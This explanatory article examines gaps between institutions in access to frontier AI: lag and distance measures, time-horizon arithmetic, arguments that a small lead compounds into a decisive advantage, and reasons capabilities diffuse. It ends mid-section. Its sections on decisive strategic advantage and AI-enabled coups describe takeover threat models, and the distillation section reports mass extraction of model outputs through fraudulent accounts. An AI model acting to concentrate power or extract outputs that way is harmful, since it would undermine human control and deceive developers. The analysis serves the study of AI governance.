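# Unequal access to frontier AI and lasting capability gaps between institutions

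## What a capability gap between institutions is

A capability gap between two institutions is the difference between the strongest artificial intelligence (AI) that each can put to use. Frontier models are the most capable AI models at a given time, whether or not their developers have released them. Few organisations build them. The leading developers are the American companies Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and the Chinese companies Moonshot, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai are some months behind. Nearly all other institutions, including ministries, regulators, banks and universities, pay one of these companies for AI, download a free model, or do without.

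These gaps matter for AI governance because institutions bargain with and supervise one another, and an institution with much stronger AI may have an advantage in both. People disagree about how long the gaps will last. Some expect a small lead to compound until the leader is one or more model generations ahead. Others point out that rivals have so far matched each advance within months.

### What an institution may lack

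Very few institutions own a frontier model. Most rely on access to a supplier's model, and the supplier can withdraw it, raise its price, decide which questions it will answer and choose which versions to sell. An institution that owns its model doesn't depend on a supplier for any of this.

Access is of little use without compute, the computing power needed to train, test and run models. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) argues that people wrongly equate releasing a model with making it accessible. Its example is Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta lets anyone download. Running it locally, even at reduced numerical precision, took at least eight specialised chips costing about $200,000 at early-2025 prices, not counting servers, electricity and staff. That model has 405 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Kimi K3, which Moonshot announced in July 2026,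 has 2.8 trillion, about seven times as many. Compute also limits how many copies of a model an institution can run at once and how fast they run, so two institutions with the same model can get very different amounts of work out of it.

A capability gap also depends on absorption, an institution's ability to turn access into completed work through staff, data, procurement and changed procedures. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), a survey and data review, suggests how often organisations fall short at this stage. Of those that adopt freely downloadable models, 51% get them into production, compared with 63% for models bought from an AI developer, according to the summary in Business Standard (2026). Asked about obstacles, 27% of the software developers surveyed named infrastructure costs, 26% security and compliance, and 24% maintenance, while only 17% said the models were not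 good enough. These respondents work in the part of the economy that finds AI easiest to adopt, so a survey of tax offices, for example, might show considerably worse results.

### The ladder of access

Staff at the leading labs have the most access, including to internal models, which a developer uses but has not released. Partners and government agencies that a lab selects come next. Access designed to give chosen users, such as people who defend computer networks, a capability before others get it is usually called differential access.

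Paying customers come next. They can use closed models only through the developer, with safeguards that make the model refuse some requests, such as help with a cyberattack. Below them are the users of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run. Nobody can switch such a model off from outside, but users have to find or rent the hardware, which limits how good a model they can run. According to Mozilla, in September 2026 the best model that fit on a single server scored ten points below the top score on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a composite of benchmark results, and the best model for a single graphics chip scored 23 points below it. At the bottom are institutions that barely use AI or still run a system bought years ago, and better models don't help them unless they adopt them.

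Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, gives some idea of how long a capability takes to spread from a developer to its customers. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) writes that Anthropic's employees were using the model from 24 February 2026 and that it launched on 7 April to partners in Project Glasswing, a selective-access scheme. Customers at large got Claude Fable 5 on 9 June. scaling01 takes Fable 5 to be a smaller model made by distillation, which means training it on the outputs of a stronger model, with extra safety training added. Employees therefore led partners by about six weeks, and partners led customers by nine. The February date is uncertain because the version employees used then may have differed from the one launched in April.

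The ladder ranks institutions only by their access to AI. A ministry may have a licence for the best model on sale but nobody authorised to give it case files. In that case, a small firm with an open-weight model and two good engineers is ahead of the ministry in capability.

### Lag and distance

Commentators usually state a gap as a lag, the number of months since the leader reached the follower's present level. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) measures the lag from the date a closed model first scored at least as high as an open-weight model to the date the open-weight model was released. GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026, scored 51 on the Artificial Analysis index, a level that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had reached 3.4 months earlier. The best closed model at the time, Claude Fable 5, scored 60. The nine-point difference is the capability distance, which the lag does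 not measure. The lag would still have been 3.4 months if Fable 5 had scored 52 or 90.

This kind of lag is what scaling01 calls a backward-looking gap, which is how long ago the leader was at the follower's current level. It is a matter of record. Followers usually care about the forward-looking gap, which is how long they will take to reach the leader's current level. That is a forecast, and it depends on assumptions about the follower's money, chips and talent.

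For example, scaling01 placed Kimi K3, released on 16 July 2026, on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), where the research institute Epoch AI gives each model a single score fitted to its results on many benchmarks. K3 scored between OpenAI models released on 5 February and 5 March, so its backward-looking gap was 4.4 to 5.3 months. To estimate the forward-looking gap, scaling01 extended Moonshot's trend, which reaches Mythos Preview's estimated score around 23 December 2026. That is 8.6 months after Mythos Preview's launch, with a 90% range of roughly seven to ten and a half months.

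The difference between five months and 8.6 months is less meaningful than it seems, because the two gaps are measured from different dates. The forward-looking gap of 8.6 months starts in April, when Mythos Preview went to its partners. Counted from K3's release in July, Moonshot's remaining wait is a little over five months, about the same as the backward-looking gap.

The backward-looking and forward-looking gaps differ when the leader and follower improve at different speeds. If both trends are steady, the backward-looking gap is the distance divided by the leader's speed, and the forward-looking gap is the distance divided by the follower's speed. scaling01 puts Anthropic's progress at 25 ECI points a year and Moonshot's at 13.8. At those speeds, a ten-point distance is a backward-looking gap of less than five months and a forward-looking gap of almost nine. Quoting only the backward-looking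 gap makes a slower follower's position look better than it is.

The lag between open and closed models also varies by domain. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at six to seven months for cyber capabilities, longer than the general figure. But Kimi K3 led every closed model on one website-coding test when it was released.

### What counts as a generation

People also say that one institution is "a generation" behind another, meaning that the gap in capability between them is the size of the gap between one flagship model and its successor. For example, OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and GPT-5.5 on 23 April 2026. Epoch AI scores GPT-5 at 150.0 on the ECI and GPT-5.5 at 158.7, an increase of nearly nine points in eight and a half months.

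Version numbers alone are a poor guide to such steps. GPT-5.1 came out between the two and scored 149.6, no better than GPT-5. Claude Opus 4.6, released less than three months after Opus 4.5, scored five points higher. The word is therefore loose, but eight or nine ECI points is a reasonable estimate of what it means.

By that measure, a lag of a few months can amount to a generation. Epoch AI found that from January to May 2026 the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months. The average gap in scores was eight points, which Epoch AI compares to the step from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5. OpenAI took more than eight months to make that step. Much of the difference between the two durations comes from how Epoch AI decides that a model has caught up. Because its scores carry statistical error, it recomputes them on many resampled sets of benchmark results and counts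 an open-weight model as level with an older leader if it scores higher in at least 5% of them. Comparing the scores strictly increases the lag to six months. This fits the eight-point gap better, since the frontier rises about 14 points a year and so takes about seven months to rise eight points.

### How a constant lag can hide a growing distance

Index points have no everyday meaning, so many analysts prefer to measure gaps by the length of task that a model can finish. The evaluation group METR developed the standard measure. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the time a human expert needs for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. METR tests models on tasks from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, fits a curve to each model's chance of success as tasks get longer, and finds where the curve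 crosses 50%. A model with a five-hour horizon usually finishes a five-hour task in much less than five hours.

These horizons have grown exponentially, and the conversion from lag to distance follows from that. Suppose the leader's horizon doubles every D months. Then L months ago it had been through L/D fewer doublings and was shorter by a factor of 2^(L/D). A follower with a lag of L months stands today where the leader stood then, so the ratio between their horizons is

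ratio = 2^(L/D)

Mozilla fitted METR's data in September 2026 and estimated that open-weight models lag closed models by about 4.4 months, and that the length of task closed models can manage doubles every 5.5 months. The leader can therefore manage tasks 2^(4.4/5.5), or about 1.74, times as long as the follower can. If the leader can manage a 12-hour task, about what Claude Opus 4.6 could do, the follower can manage one of just under seven hours. The same lag in time produces a larger gap in capability when models improve faster. If the doubling time fell to two months, the ratio would be 2^(4.4/2), or about 4.6, which is more than two and a half times as large, and the follower could manage tasks of about two and a half hours.

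The result depends heavily on D, and estimates of D vary with the period covered. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives 196 days for models since 2019, 131 days for those since 2023 and 89 days for those since 2024.

| Doubling time of the leader's horizon | Basis | Ratio at a lag of 4.4 months | Follower's horizon when the leader's is 12 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.5 months | METR, models since 2019 | 1.6 | 7.5 hours |
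| 5.5 months | Mozilla, closed models | 1.74 | 6.9 hours |
| 4.3 months | METR, models since 2023 | 2.0 | 5.9 hours |
| 2.9 months | METR, models since 2024 | 2.85 | 4.2 hours |
| 2 months | Supposed, for illustration | 4.6 | 2.6 hours |

There is some evidence for a doubling time of two months. The essay *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* estimates a time horizon of about five hours for Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, which was released two and a half months later. That works out to one doubling every two months. But one pair of models is weak evidence, and the estimates are uncertain, with METR's interval for Opus 4.5 running from under three hours to over 12.

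Halving the doubling time squares the ratio, so 1.74 becomes 3.0. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's finding that capabilities now advance roughly twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to three times as fast. If that is right, followers who have kept a constant time lag have still fallen further behind in capability.

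The formula assumes a constant lag, which requires the follower's horizon to double as fast as the leader's. In Mozilla's fit, the follower's horizon doubles every 3.9 months and the leader's every 5.5, so the lag was shrinking, although these figures are often cited as evidence of a steady gap. If both rates continued, the open-weight models would catch up in about 11 months, but I would not put much weight on that projection.

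Time horizons are uncertain when stated in hours. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis allowing for uncertainty in how long humans take. Doubling times changed by less than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could shift every horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Because such an error would shift the leader's and the follower's horizons similarly, it would affect the ratio between them less than it would affect either horizon. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with data on real work inside OpenAI and Google, at 80% success, and finds the benchmark horizons 33 and 41 times as long.

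Gaps of equal ratio are also not equally hard to close. The statistical reanalysis in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) shows that going from a time horizon of three minutes to 30 was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold jumps. METR says measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that capabilities are getting harder to measure.

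A capability gap between two models matters only for some work. Mozilla points out that in the September 2026 comparison, both kinds of model could do tasks shorter than eight hours, and neither could do tasks longer than 12. An institution whose tasks were all shorter than eight hours lost nothing by using the weaker model.

### When a gap is durable

A gap is durable if it outlasts several release cycles, or if it lets the leader block the follower from catching up. According to Epoch AI's data, OpenAI released GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 seven to 12 weeks apart. At that pace, a four-month lead lasts about two cycles and is little more than a head start, while a lead that rivals still cannot close after a year has lasted five or six cycles and is durable.

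A capability gap between institutions can persist even when each particular advantage is short-lived. Epoch AI found an average lag of three months for open-weight models between January 2023 and October 2025, and four months in early 2026. Each advantage of the closed models wore off fairly quickly, but the closed models stayed ahead. For a court that wants its files translated, a standing four-month lag is a nuisance because it delays the arrival of a good enough model. A regulator examining a company that uses the newest model is at a disadvantage throughout the examination, because its own model is always older.

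A leader can block rivals from catching up by keeping its best model internal. Distillation requires access to the stronger model's outputs, so this closes that route, or at least narrows it. The leader can also keep its methods secret. When METR assessed how far AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, the company had the right to redact non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) quotes the reason, which was to withhold "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Companies in many industries guard trade secrets like this, but a rival can still make the same discoveries independently, so secrecy makes a gap last only if the leader advances faster than the rival can repeat its work.

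## The view that a small lead grows into a lasting one

Some people expect the leader in AI to advance faster than its rivals can reproduce its work, so that a lead of a few months would grow instead of shrinking. The idea predates today's models and began as a question about who could take over the world.

### Decisive strategic advantage

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asked what would happen if one project built a machine far more intelligent than people before anyone else did. He thought the project might gain a "decisive strategic advantage". Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), a speculative essay from a research group that studies the arrival of advanced AI, quotes his definition of the term as technological and other advantages "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". A project could have this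 advantage and never use it. Bostrom thought the outcome depended largely on how quickly the machine improved. If it went from human level to far beyond it within weeks, a rival a few months behind would hardly have started by the time the leader finished.

Early readers doubted that one project could get so far ahead of everyone else. In the discussion under KatjaGrace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a reading-group post on Bostrom's chapter, one estimate was that a team with a billion-dollar budget would have to become about 10,000 times more productive to outcompete the rest of the world. The AI researcher Paul Christiano replied that even this would give the team only a modest fraction of world output, and that at 1,000 times it would still be smaller than the world's militaries. He thought others were more likely to confiscate such a firm's assets by force than the firm was to start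 stealing theirs. He accepted that a very fast jump in capability could bring a decisive advantage, especially if it surprised most of the world, but otherwise saw little reason to think of AI as exceptional.

### Whether gradual progress rules it out

Christiano developed the case for gradual progress in a 2018 post, *Takeoff Speeds*. By then, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, he had succeeded the economist Robin Hanson as its leading defender. His main argument was that people can usually build a slightly worse version of a technology first, and that a slightly worse version of a very powerful AI would have almost as large an effect. The world would therefore change a great deal before any project had the strongest system, and rivals would be close behind with systems nearly as good. Christiano's slogan was that the future would be like the Industrial Revolution,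 but 10 to 100 times faster.

Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, accepts the slogan but still puts the chance of a decisive advantage at 30% or more. He draws his evidence from military history. Iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860, and fighter planes of almost any year could have shot down those of 30 years earlier until they ran out of ammunition. Kokotajlo concludes that on several occasions in the last 300 years, the strongest state could have conquered the world of 30 years before. No state ever had a 30-year lead over all the others. But if progress runs 10 to 100 times as fast, the lead required shrinks to between three years and just under four months, and technology companies sometimes have leads of that length.

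He then used a simple model to explain how one project could get so far ahead without inventing more than the rest of the world combined. In this model, every project makes discoveries and decides whether to publish or hoard each one. A project can use all published discoveries plus its own hoard. The project with the largest hoard has the most to work with, even if it makes only a small share of all discoveries, because its rivals can't use one another's hoards either.

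Kokotajlo later found a mistake in this argument and withdrew it in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*. He had confused a lead counted in discoveries with a lead counted in time. Suppose two identical cars accelerate onto a motorway, one three seconds after the other. The distance between them grows, but the second car stays three seconds behind. The same happens if all projects hoard all their discoveries. But suppose the leading project makes only 10% of its new discoveries and takes the rest from the public pool. The pool then acts like a tailwind that pushes both cars equally and provides most of their acceleration. The distance still grows slightly, but the lead in time collapses because the follower covers that distance much faster.

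Whether faster progress lets the leader dominate depends on how much projects share. Suppose a project has a three-year lead when domination would require a 30-year lead, and progress then becomes ten times as fast, so that domination requires only a three-year lead. If projects hoard all their discoveries, the leader keeps its three-year lead, which is now enough to dominate. If nearly all the acceleration comes from shared discoveries, the lead shrinks to about four months, which is still only about a tenth of what domination requires.

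The argument therefore holds only if the leader produces a large share of the progress in its field and keeps it secret. Kokotajlo guesses that one company doing 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably be enough, but he does not explain how he arrived at that figure. He also reports that Christiano conceded that a major power could pull ahead technologically and win a war easily, and doubted this only for smaller bodies such as companies. Kokotajlo answers that a company would not have to fight its government if it could use better technology to gain control of it through lobbying and activism.

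Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay series Situational Awareness applies the same reasoning to states. In the Gulf War of 1991, a coalition with equipment 20 to 30 years more advanced destroyed Iraq's dug-in army, the fourth-largest in the world, in a ground war of 100 hours. The coalition lost 31 tanks and Iraq lost more than 3,000. Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than any human, to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade, so a lead of one to three years, or perhaps only months, could be as decisive. This would require factories and laboratories to keep pace with the AI, and the leading state to keep its lead. He was pessimistic about the second condition because he thought security at American labs was so poor that China could steal the key algorithms, or even a finished model.

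The belief that a lead in AI will be decisive can affect how states act, whether or not it is true. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), writing for the research organisation RAND, warn that if states expect the first to build advanced AI to gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage, they would enter an all-out race that would itself endanger the United States. They recommend making the country resilient enough to cope with a rival's AI-enabled forces.

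### How each advantage feeds the next

In the commercial form of the argument, one company starts with a somewhat better model than its rivals. The model attracts customers and investors, and the company spends their money on compute. It can outbid its rivals for chips because, as Forethought points out, better algorithms get more out of each chip. With more compute, the company trains larger models, runs more experiments and sets more copies of its AI to work on research. Its competitors can't use what those copies discover as long as the company keeps it secret. The more the AI helps with research, the less reason the company has to sell it to rivals, so it starts to keep its best system for itself. The rivals then work with weaker tools, earn less and buy less compute.

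A loop like this makes the leader grow, but its proportional lead widens only if it grows at a faster rate than the follower. KatjaGrace raised this problem in 2014 by asking why intelligence should explode when money, which people can also invest to make more of it, grows at a steady rate. Two investors who both earn 7% a year, for example, keep the same ratio between their fortunes.

RAND's *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026) examines when a small lead in AI would grow into a lasting one. It models two economies competing in artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. The model tracks the gaps between them in technology, deployment and hardware, and in some versions capital. A lead can compound because AI improves AI, because wide use generates data that improves the AI, or because profits pay for more hardware. The author's summary of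 the same title reports 4,000 runs with different assumptions. In 40% to 60% of them, depending on how long the initial advantage lasted and how fast capital adjusted, the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's and the gap was still widening. In runs where AI improved AI, this took a median of about ten years and sometimes only three.

Those percentages depend on which assumptions the modeller chose to try, so they are not probabilities. The model also leaves out third countries and alliances, and according to its summary, the results are not calibrated forecasts. The runs are more informative about which step matters most. AI improving AI played a part in 96% of the cases that reached the threshold. Only 82 of the 4,000 runs, about 2%, reached it through accumulation alone, nearly all through hardware, and they took a median of 14.5 years. Data from wide use was almost never enough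 by itself, although technology companies often cite it as their great advantage.

The runs also suggest that a follower can break the hardware loop fairly late. When the follower slowed the leader's research and restricted its ability to scale up, it avoided the outcome in more than 90% of the accumulation cases, even if it waited until the leader's income was five times its own. The same response worked in only 12% of the cases where AI was improving AI. The compounding argument therefore depends mostly on automated AI research, and much less on money and chips.

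### Keeping the best system inside

Delaney and Acharya (2025), in *The Hidden AI Frontier*, focus on why a leading developer would withhold its best system. Developers keep every major model in-house for months before release, partly for safety testing. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it had another model that could win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, but customers would not get it for months. Google's engineers had a coding assistant, trained on the company's own data, that outsiders could not use. Delaney and Acharya argue that the closer AI comes to doing a researcher's job, the less sense it makes for a developer to share it with competitors. They expect the gap between internal and public models to grow, and they think developers may never release some important systems.

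Withholding its best product loses a company revenue, which it needs to buy compute in an earlier step of the loop. *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* lists this among the forces that shorten a lead, since a company that hoards its technology may lose out to rivals that sell theirs. In 2019 Kokotajlo had argued that investors and parent companies could fund a leading project for about five years, and pointed to DeepMind, which was losing about a billion dollars a year. By 2025, according to Delaney and Acharya, a single frontier training run cost nearly that much. A leader that relied on investors instead of sales would now need them to accept much larger losses.

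A developer can get around the conflict by selling a weaker model and keeping a better one for its own researchers, as Anthropic may have done with Claude Fable 5 while its staff used Claude Mythos Preview. The developer still earns money from the public, but it also gives rivals a model to distil from. How much of its lead it gives away then depends on how much rivals can gain by copying.

The other premise is that the leader can protect what it withholds, but Delaney and Acharya think the labs' security is weak. In 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal communications and obtained information about how its researchers design models. In July 2025 a US government employee accidentally leaked access to at least 52 internal xAI models. Google described its security for Gemini 2.5 as in line with the second of RAND's five security levels, the fifth of which would withstand the world's most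 capable attackers. A rival that steals a released model is still behind the leader, so the internal model is the one worth stealing. If that model can also do AI research, the thief can use it to build its successors, so secrecy protects the lead only until the theft.

### Outgrowing the rest of the world

Forethought asks whether a country could gain a decisive advantage peacefully, through economic growth. Under ordinary exponential growth it could not. If American output is eight times British output and both grow at the same rate, the ratio stays at eight. AGI might change this because a country could turn output directly into more labour, in the form of chips and robots, and the additional labour would produce more output. The growth rate would then rise with the size of the economy. In the simplest version, output Y follows

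dY/dt = kY², so Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

where Y₀ is output at the start and k is a constant. The growth rate is kY, so an economy twice as large grows twice as fast. Suppose the leader starts at twice the follower's size and the two neither trade nor copy each other:

| Leader's output, as a multiple of its starting level | Follower's output, as a multiple of its starting level | Leader's output relative to the follower's |
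|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 1.33 | 3 |
| 4 | 1.6 | 5 |
| 10 | 1.82 | 11 |
| 50 | 1.96 | 51 |

The equation cannot hold for long, because it makes output infinite at a finite date. Forethought also acknowledges that most economists do not expect AGI to accelerate growth much.

The United States produces about a quarter of world output. If the other countries traded with one another, they would together be the larger economy and would outgrow it, so a country or bloc needs to start with more than half of world output to keep its lead. Forethought thinks a country could plausibly reach that share, because Britain's share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution and a similar rise would take the United States to about 70%. A 25% share cannot literally rise eightfold, but multiplying the ratio of American to other output, one to three, by eight gives roughly that figure. The United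 States and its allies together already produce more than half. Cutting off trade would hurt the leader too, since no country can make advanced chips alone, but a government might accept a few bad years in exchange for permanent dominance.

The essay says its weakest premise is that the leader can stop others from copying. China and Japan grew faster than the United States for decades in the twentieth century by adopting technology that others had invented. When OpenAI announced o1, a model that reasons at length before answering, the announcement alone made such models much easier to reproduce. American companies would also compete to sell AI to, say, German manufacturers, whose factories and skilled workers the AI needs, and the new machines would then be in Germany. To prevent this, a government would have to block sales that make its own country richer. Forethought considers such a block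 most likely if the United States and its allies extend their controls on chip exports to outgrow authoritarian states.

A single company would find it easier to refuse such sales, but it would have to grow much more. In Forethought's example, a company with a monopoly on frontier AI acquires $1 trillion of factories and machines and has nine months before a rival catches up. To overtake the $400 trillion owned by everyone else in that time, it would have to double its holdings every month. The essay's original estimate was one doubling a year soon after AGI, and at that rate overtaking everyone else would take almost nine years. According to a later note, faster doubling is more plausible if AI research has advanced rapidly first, but the scenario still requires a monopoly, extraordinary machines and a government that does not intervene.

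### Exclusive access as a route to power

A group that wants to seize power in its own country needs a much smaller and shorter lead. Forethought's report on AI-enabled coups, also from 2025, lists exclusive access as one of three risk factors. A few people, perhaps the heads of a company or a government, could have sole access to AI for strategy, persuasion, weapons development or hacking. Small forces have carried out successful coups when they timed them well and kept other forces from intervening. A group with far better hacking tools than anyone else could disable or take over autonomous weapons at the right moment, and a lead of a few months would be long enough.

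This version does not need a lead that compounds, so evidence that rivals catch up within months barely weakens it. It does require armed forces or a civil service that depend heavily on automated systems, and few states are close to that. The plotters would also have to keep their plan secret from their own colleagues, who may number in the thousands at a large AI company. If a coup did succeed, though, it would provide a way to stop technology from spreading, which the outgrowth argument lacks. Forethought notes that a small group in control of a country, with obedient AI running its government and economy, could block the sales through which technology spreads.

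### Leaders who lost their lead

Past technological leaders did not stay ahead. Britain passed laws to keep its industrial machinery at home, but spies and entrepreneurs smuggled out blueprints and expertise. American dominance in semiconductors also eroded. Kokotajlo replies that an entire economy leaks far more than a single AI project, and that spies will not become 10 or 100 times more effective just because research does. The Soviet Union had agents inside the Manhattan Project and still needed four more years to build a bomb. The reply is convincing about espionage but less so about copying from products on sale, which followers with good AI of their own could also speed up.

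Britain lost its industrial lead to other industrial countries, but the White House's *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) notes that industrialising nations pulled away from the rest of the world. This history is therefore much stronger evidence against one permanent leader than against a lasting gap between a leading group and everybody else.

Situational Awareness recalls that OpenAI looked far ahead of Google when ChatGPT came out in late 2022, but that Google was a serious rival a year and a half later. A strongly compounding lead should have been harder to close. Holders of the view answer that the loop had barely started, because AI did little of the research at that time and the labs sold nearly everything they made. That is a fair answer, but it means that most of the historical record can't serve as evidence for either side. The view does come with a prediction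 that outsiders can check, since Kokotajlo expected the leading companies to "go quiet" early in the acceleration and hoard their discoveries.

The close race at the top is harder to reconcile with this view, but a constant lag matters more when progress is faster. If the length of task that AI can complete doubles every four months, a lab with a one-month lead can do tasks about 1.2 times as long as its rival can. If the doubling time fell to a week, the same lead would let it do tasks about 20 times as long. A near tie between labs could therefore become a large gap without any lab making a special effort, but only if research accelerated far beyond anything seen so far and the labs stopped learning from one another during that time.

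## The view that capability spreads too fast for gaps to last

The compounding argument holds only if the leader can keep its discoveries to itself, and others doubt that any AI company can do this for long. They expect each new capability to reach rival labs within months, then open-weight models, and eventually anyone with a modest budget. Mozilla, which campaigns for open models, says that these models have already caught up on capability and price, and that "the gap resets every release cycle". In September 2026 the best open model scored three points below the closed leader on the Artificial Analysis index and cost 60% as much.

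People who hold this view accept that someone is always ahead. They think the gap stays small because followers have several ways to catch up, and a leader who blocks one leaves the others open.

### Rediscovery

Much of the cost of research goes into failed attempts. A follower who knows something is possible will put more effort into it, and even a rough idea of the method rules out many dead ends. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay by Anson Ho, calls this a four-minute-mile effect, after the running time that people thought impossible until somebody achieved it.

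For example, a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months, before DeepMind had published its methods. The team knew the outline of the design but not the exact architecture or training techniques, and the outline was enough to get most of the result. Its program, RoseTTAFold, scored about 80% on a measure of structural accuracy on which AlphaFold 2 scored 90%, and probably used about half as much training compute.

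Rivals also followed OpenAI's o1, the first reasoning model, within months of its announcement in September 2024, some using several times less training compute. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek-R1 took about a tenth of the compute of o1, although its figure for o1 is largely a guess. Ho has heard, but only as hearsay, that Anthropic reproduced the technique about two weeks after the announcement. OpenAI had probably finished o1 some time earlier, which would make the real delay longer.

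Knowledge also spreads through people. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, point out that OpenAI described the architecture, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019 but disclosed almost none of this for GPT-4 in 2023. They thought such advances were by then spreading mainly through employees who changed companies. Lambert (2026), in *Open models in perpetual catch-up*, writes that Silicon Valley researchers discuss their labs' technical secrets with friends, and that Chinese labs openly build on one another's work. In Kokotajlo's model of hoarding, the leader stays ahead partly because its rivals can't use one another's discoveries. Publishing would let them do so, although the leader could read the published work too.

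### Distillation

A follower can also distil the leader's model by sending it many questions and training on the answers. The answers are most useful when they include the reasoning that led to them. *The Distillation Game* (2026) tested this on Llama-3.2-3B, a small open-weight model that initially solved under 1% of a set of school-level word problems. Training on questions and correct answers alone raised its score to 3.4%, while training on worked solutions from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models raised it to between 52% and 55%. On harder competition problems, worked solutions added only one to five points more than answers alone. Summaries of the reasoning also helped, though less than the full text.

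DeepSeek distilled R1 into several smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen family. Ho lists the results on AIME (a mathematics contest for strong school students), MATH (competition problems), and GPQA (graduate-level science questions).

| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
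| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

R1 has 671 billion parameters in total, but it uses only some of them, called active parameters, for each piece of text it produces. The largest distilled model is about a twentieth of R1's total size, yet it scores only seven points lower on AIME. The smallest scores 51 points lower on AIME and 38 lower on GPQA, but only 13 lower on MATH, which is easier. Ho would be surprised if a distilled model a hundredth the size of its teacher could keep the same broad range of abilities.

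The data for this came to about 800,000 examples, or four billion tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. Followers have collected far more from American models. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese labs of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million, Moonshot for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for 150,000. If each exchange averaged about 10,000 tokens, a rough guess, MiniMax alone could have gathered over 100 billion tokens. DeepSeek would have gathered 1.5 billion, less than it used to distil R1.

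When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Anthropic concludes that these labs' fast progress depends "in significant part" on what they extract from American models. Anthropic competes with them and supports controls on chip exports to China, so it has an interest in this conclusion. But other evidence suggests the practice is common. *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports on a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents that describe increasingly sophisticated ways of training on American models' outputs.

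### The falling cost of a fixed level

Even a follower who copies nothing from the leader's model can wait for the price to fall as chips improve and researchers publish better ways to train. Training a program to classify 93% of the images in a standard test correctly cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Training GPT-3 cost OpenAI at least $4.6 million in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic said it could match GPT-3's performance for a tenth of the price. Pilz and colleagues attribute such falls to two trends. The compute needed for a fixed level of image recognition halved every nine months between 2012 and 2022, and the compute that a dollar buys doubled about every two years. Together, these trends cut the cost of reaching a fixed level of performance by a factor of about 3.6 each year.

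A gap in money can then be converted into a gap in time. Suppose the leader has g times the follower's budget, and the cost of reaching any fixed level falls by a factor of r each year. The follower can afford the leader's present level once its cost has fallen g-fold, which takes

wait = ln(g) / ln(r) years

If costs fall 3.6-fold a year, an institution with a tenth of the leader's budget can match the leader's current capability in about 22 months. More recent estimates for language models are much higher, roughly 16-fold to 60-fold a year, because they include later stages of training and whatever developers gained from one another's models. At those rates the wait is seven to ten months. The data behind these recent estimates are noisy, and a few unusual models can change the result greatly.

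The formula leaves out growth in the follower's own budget, which would shorten the wait. Under the formula, the wait grows slowly with the budget gap, so a follower with a hundredth of the leader's budget waits only twice as long as one with a tenth.

### Shorter catch-up in each era

*Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026), from the research firm SemiAnalysis, measures how long catching up has taken in practice. It divides the history of language models into three eras. Developers mainly made models larger in the first, trained them to reason at length in the second, and trained them to carry out long tasks with tools in the third. Because every benchmark suits the models of its time, SemiAnalysis chose a different set for each era, ran most of the tests itself, and combined the scores on a scale where the era's best result is 100.

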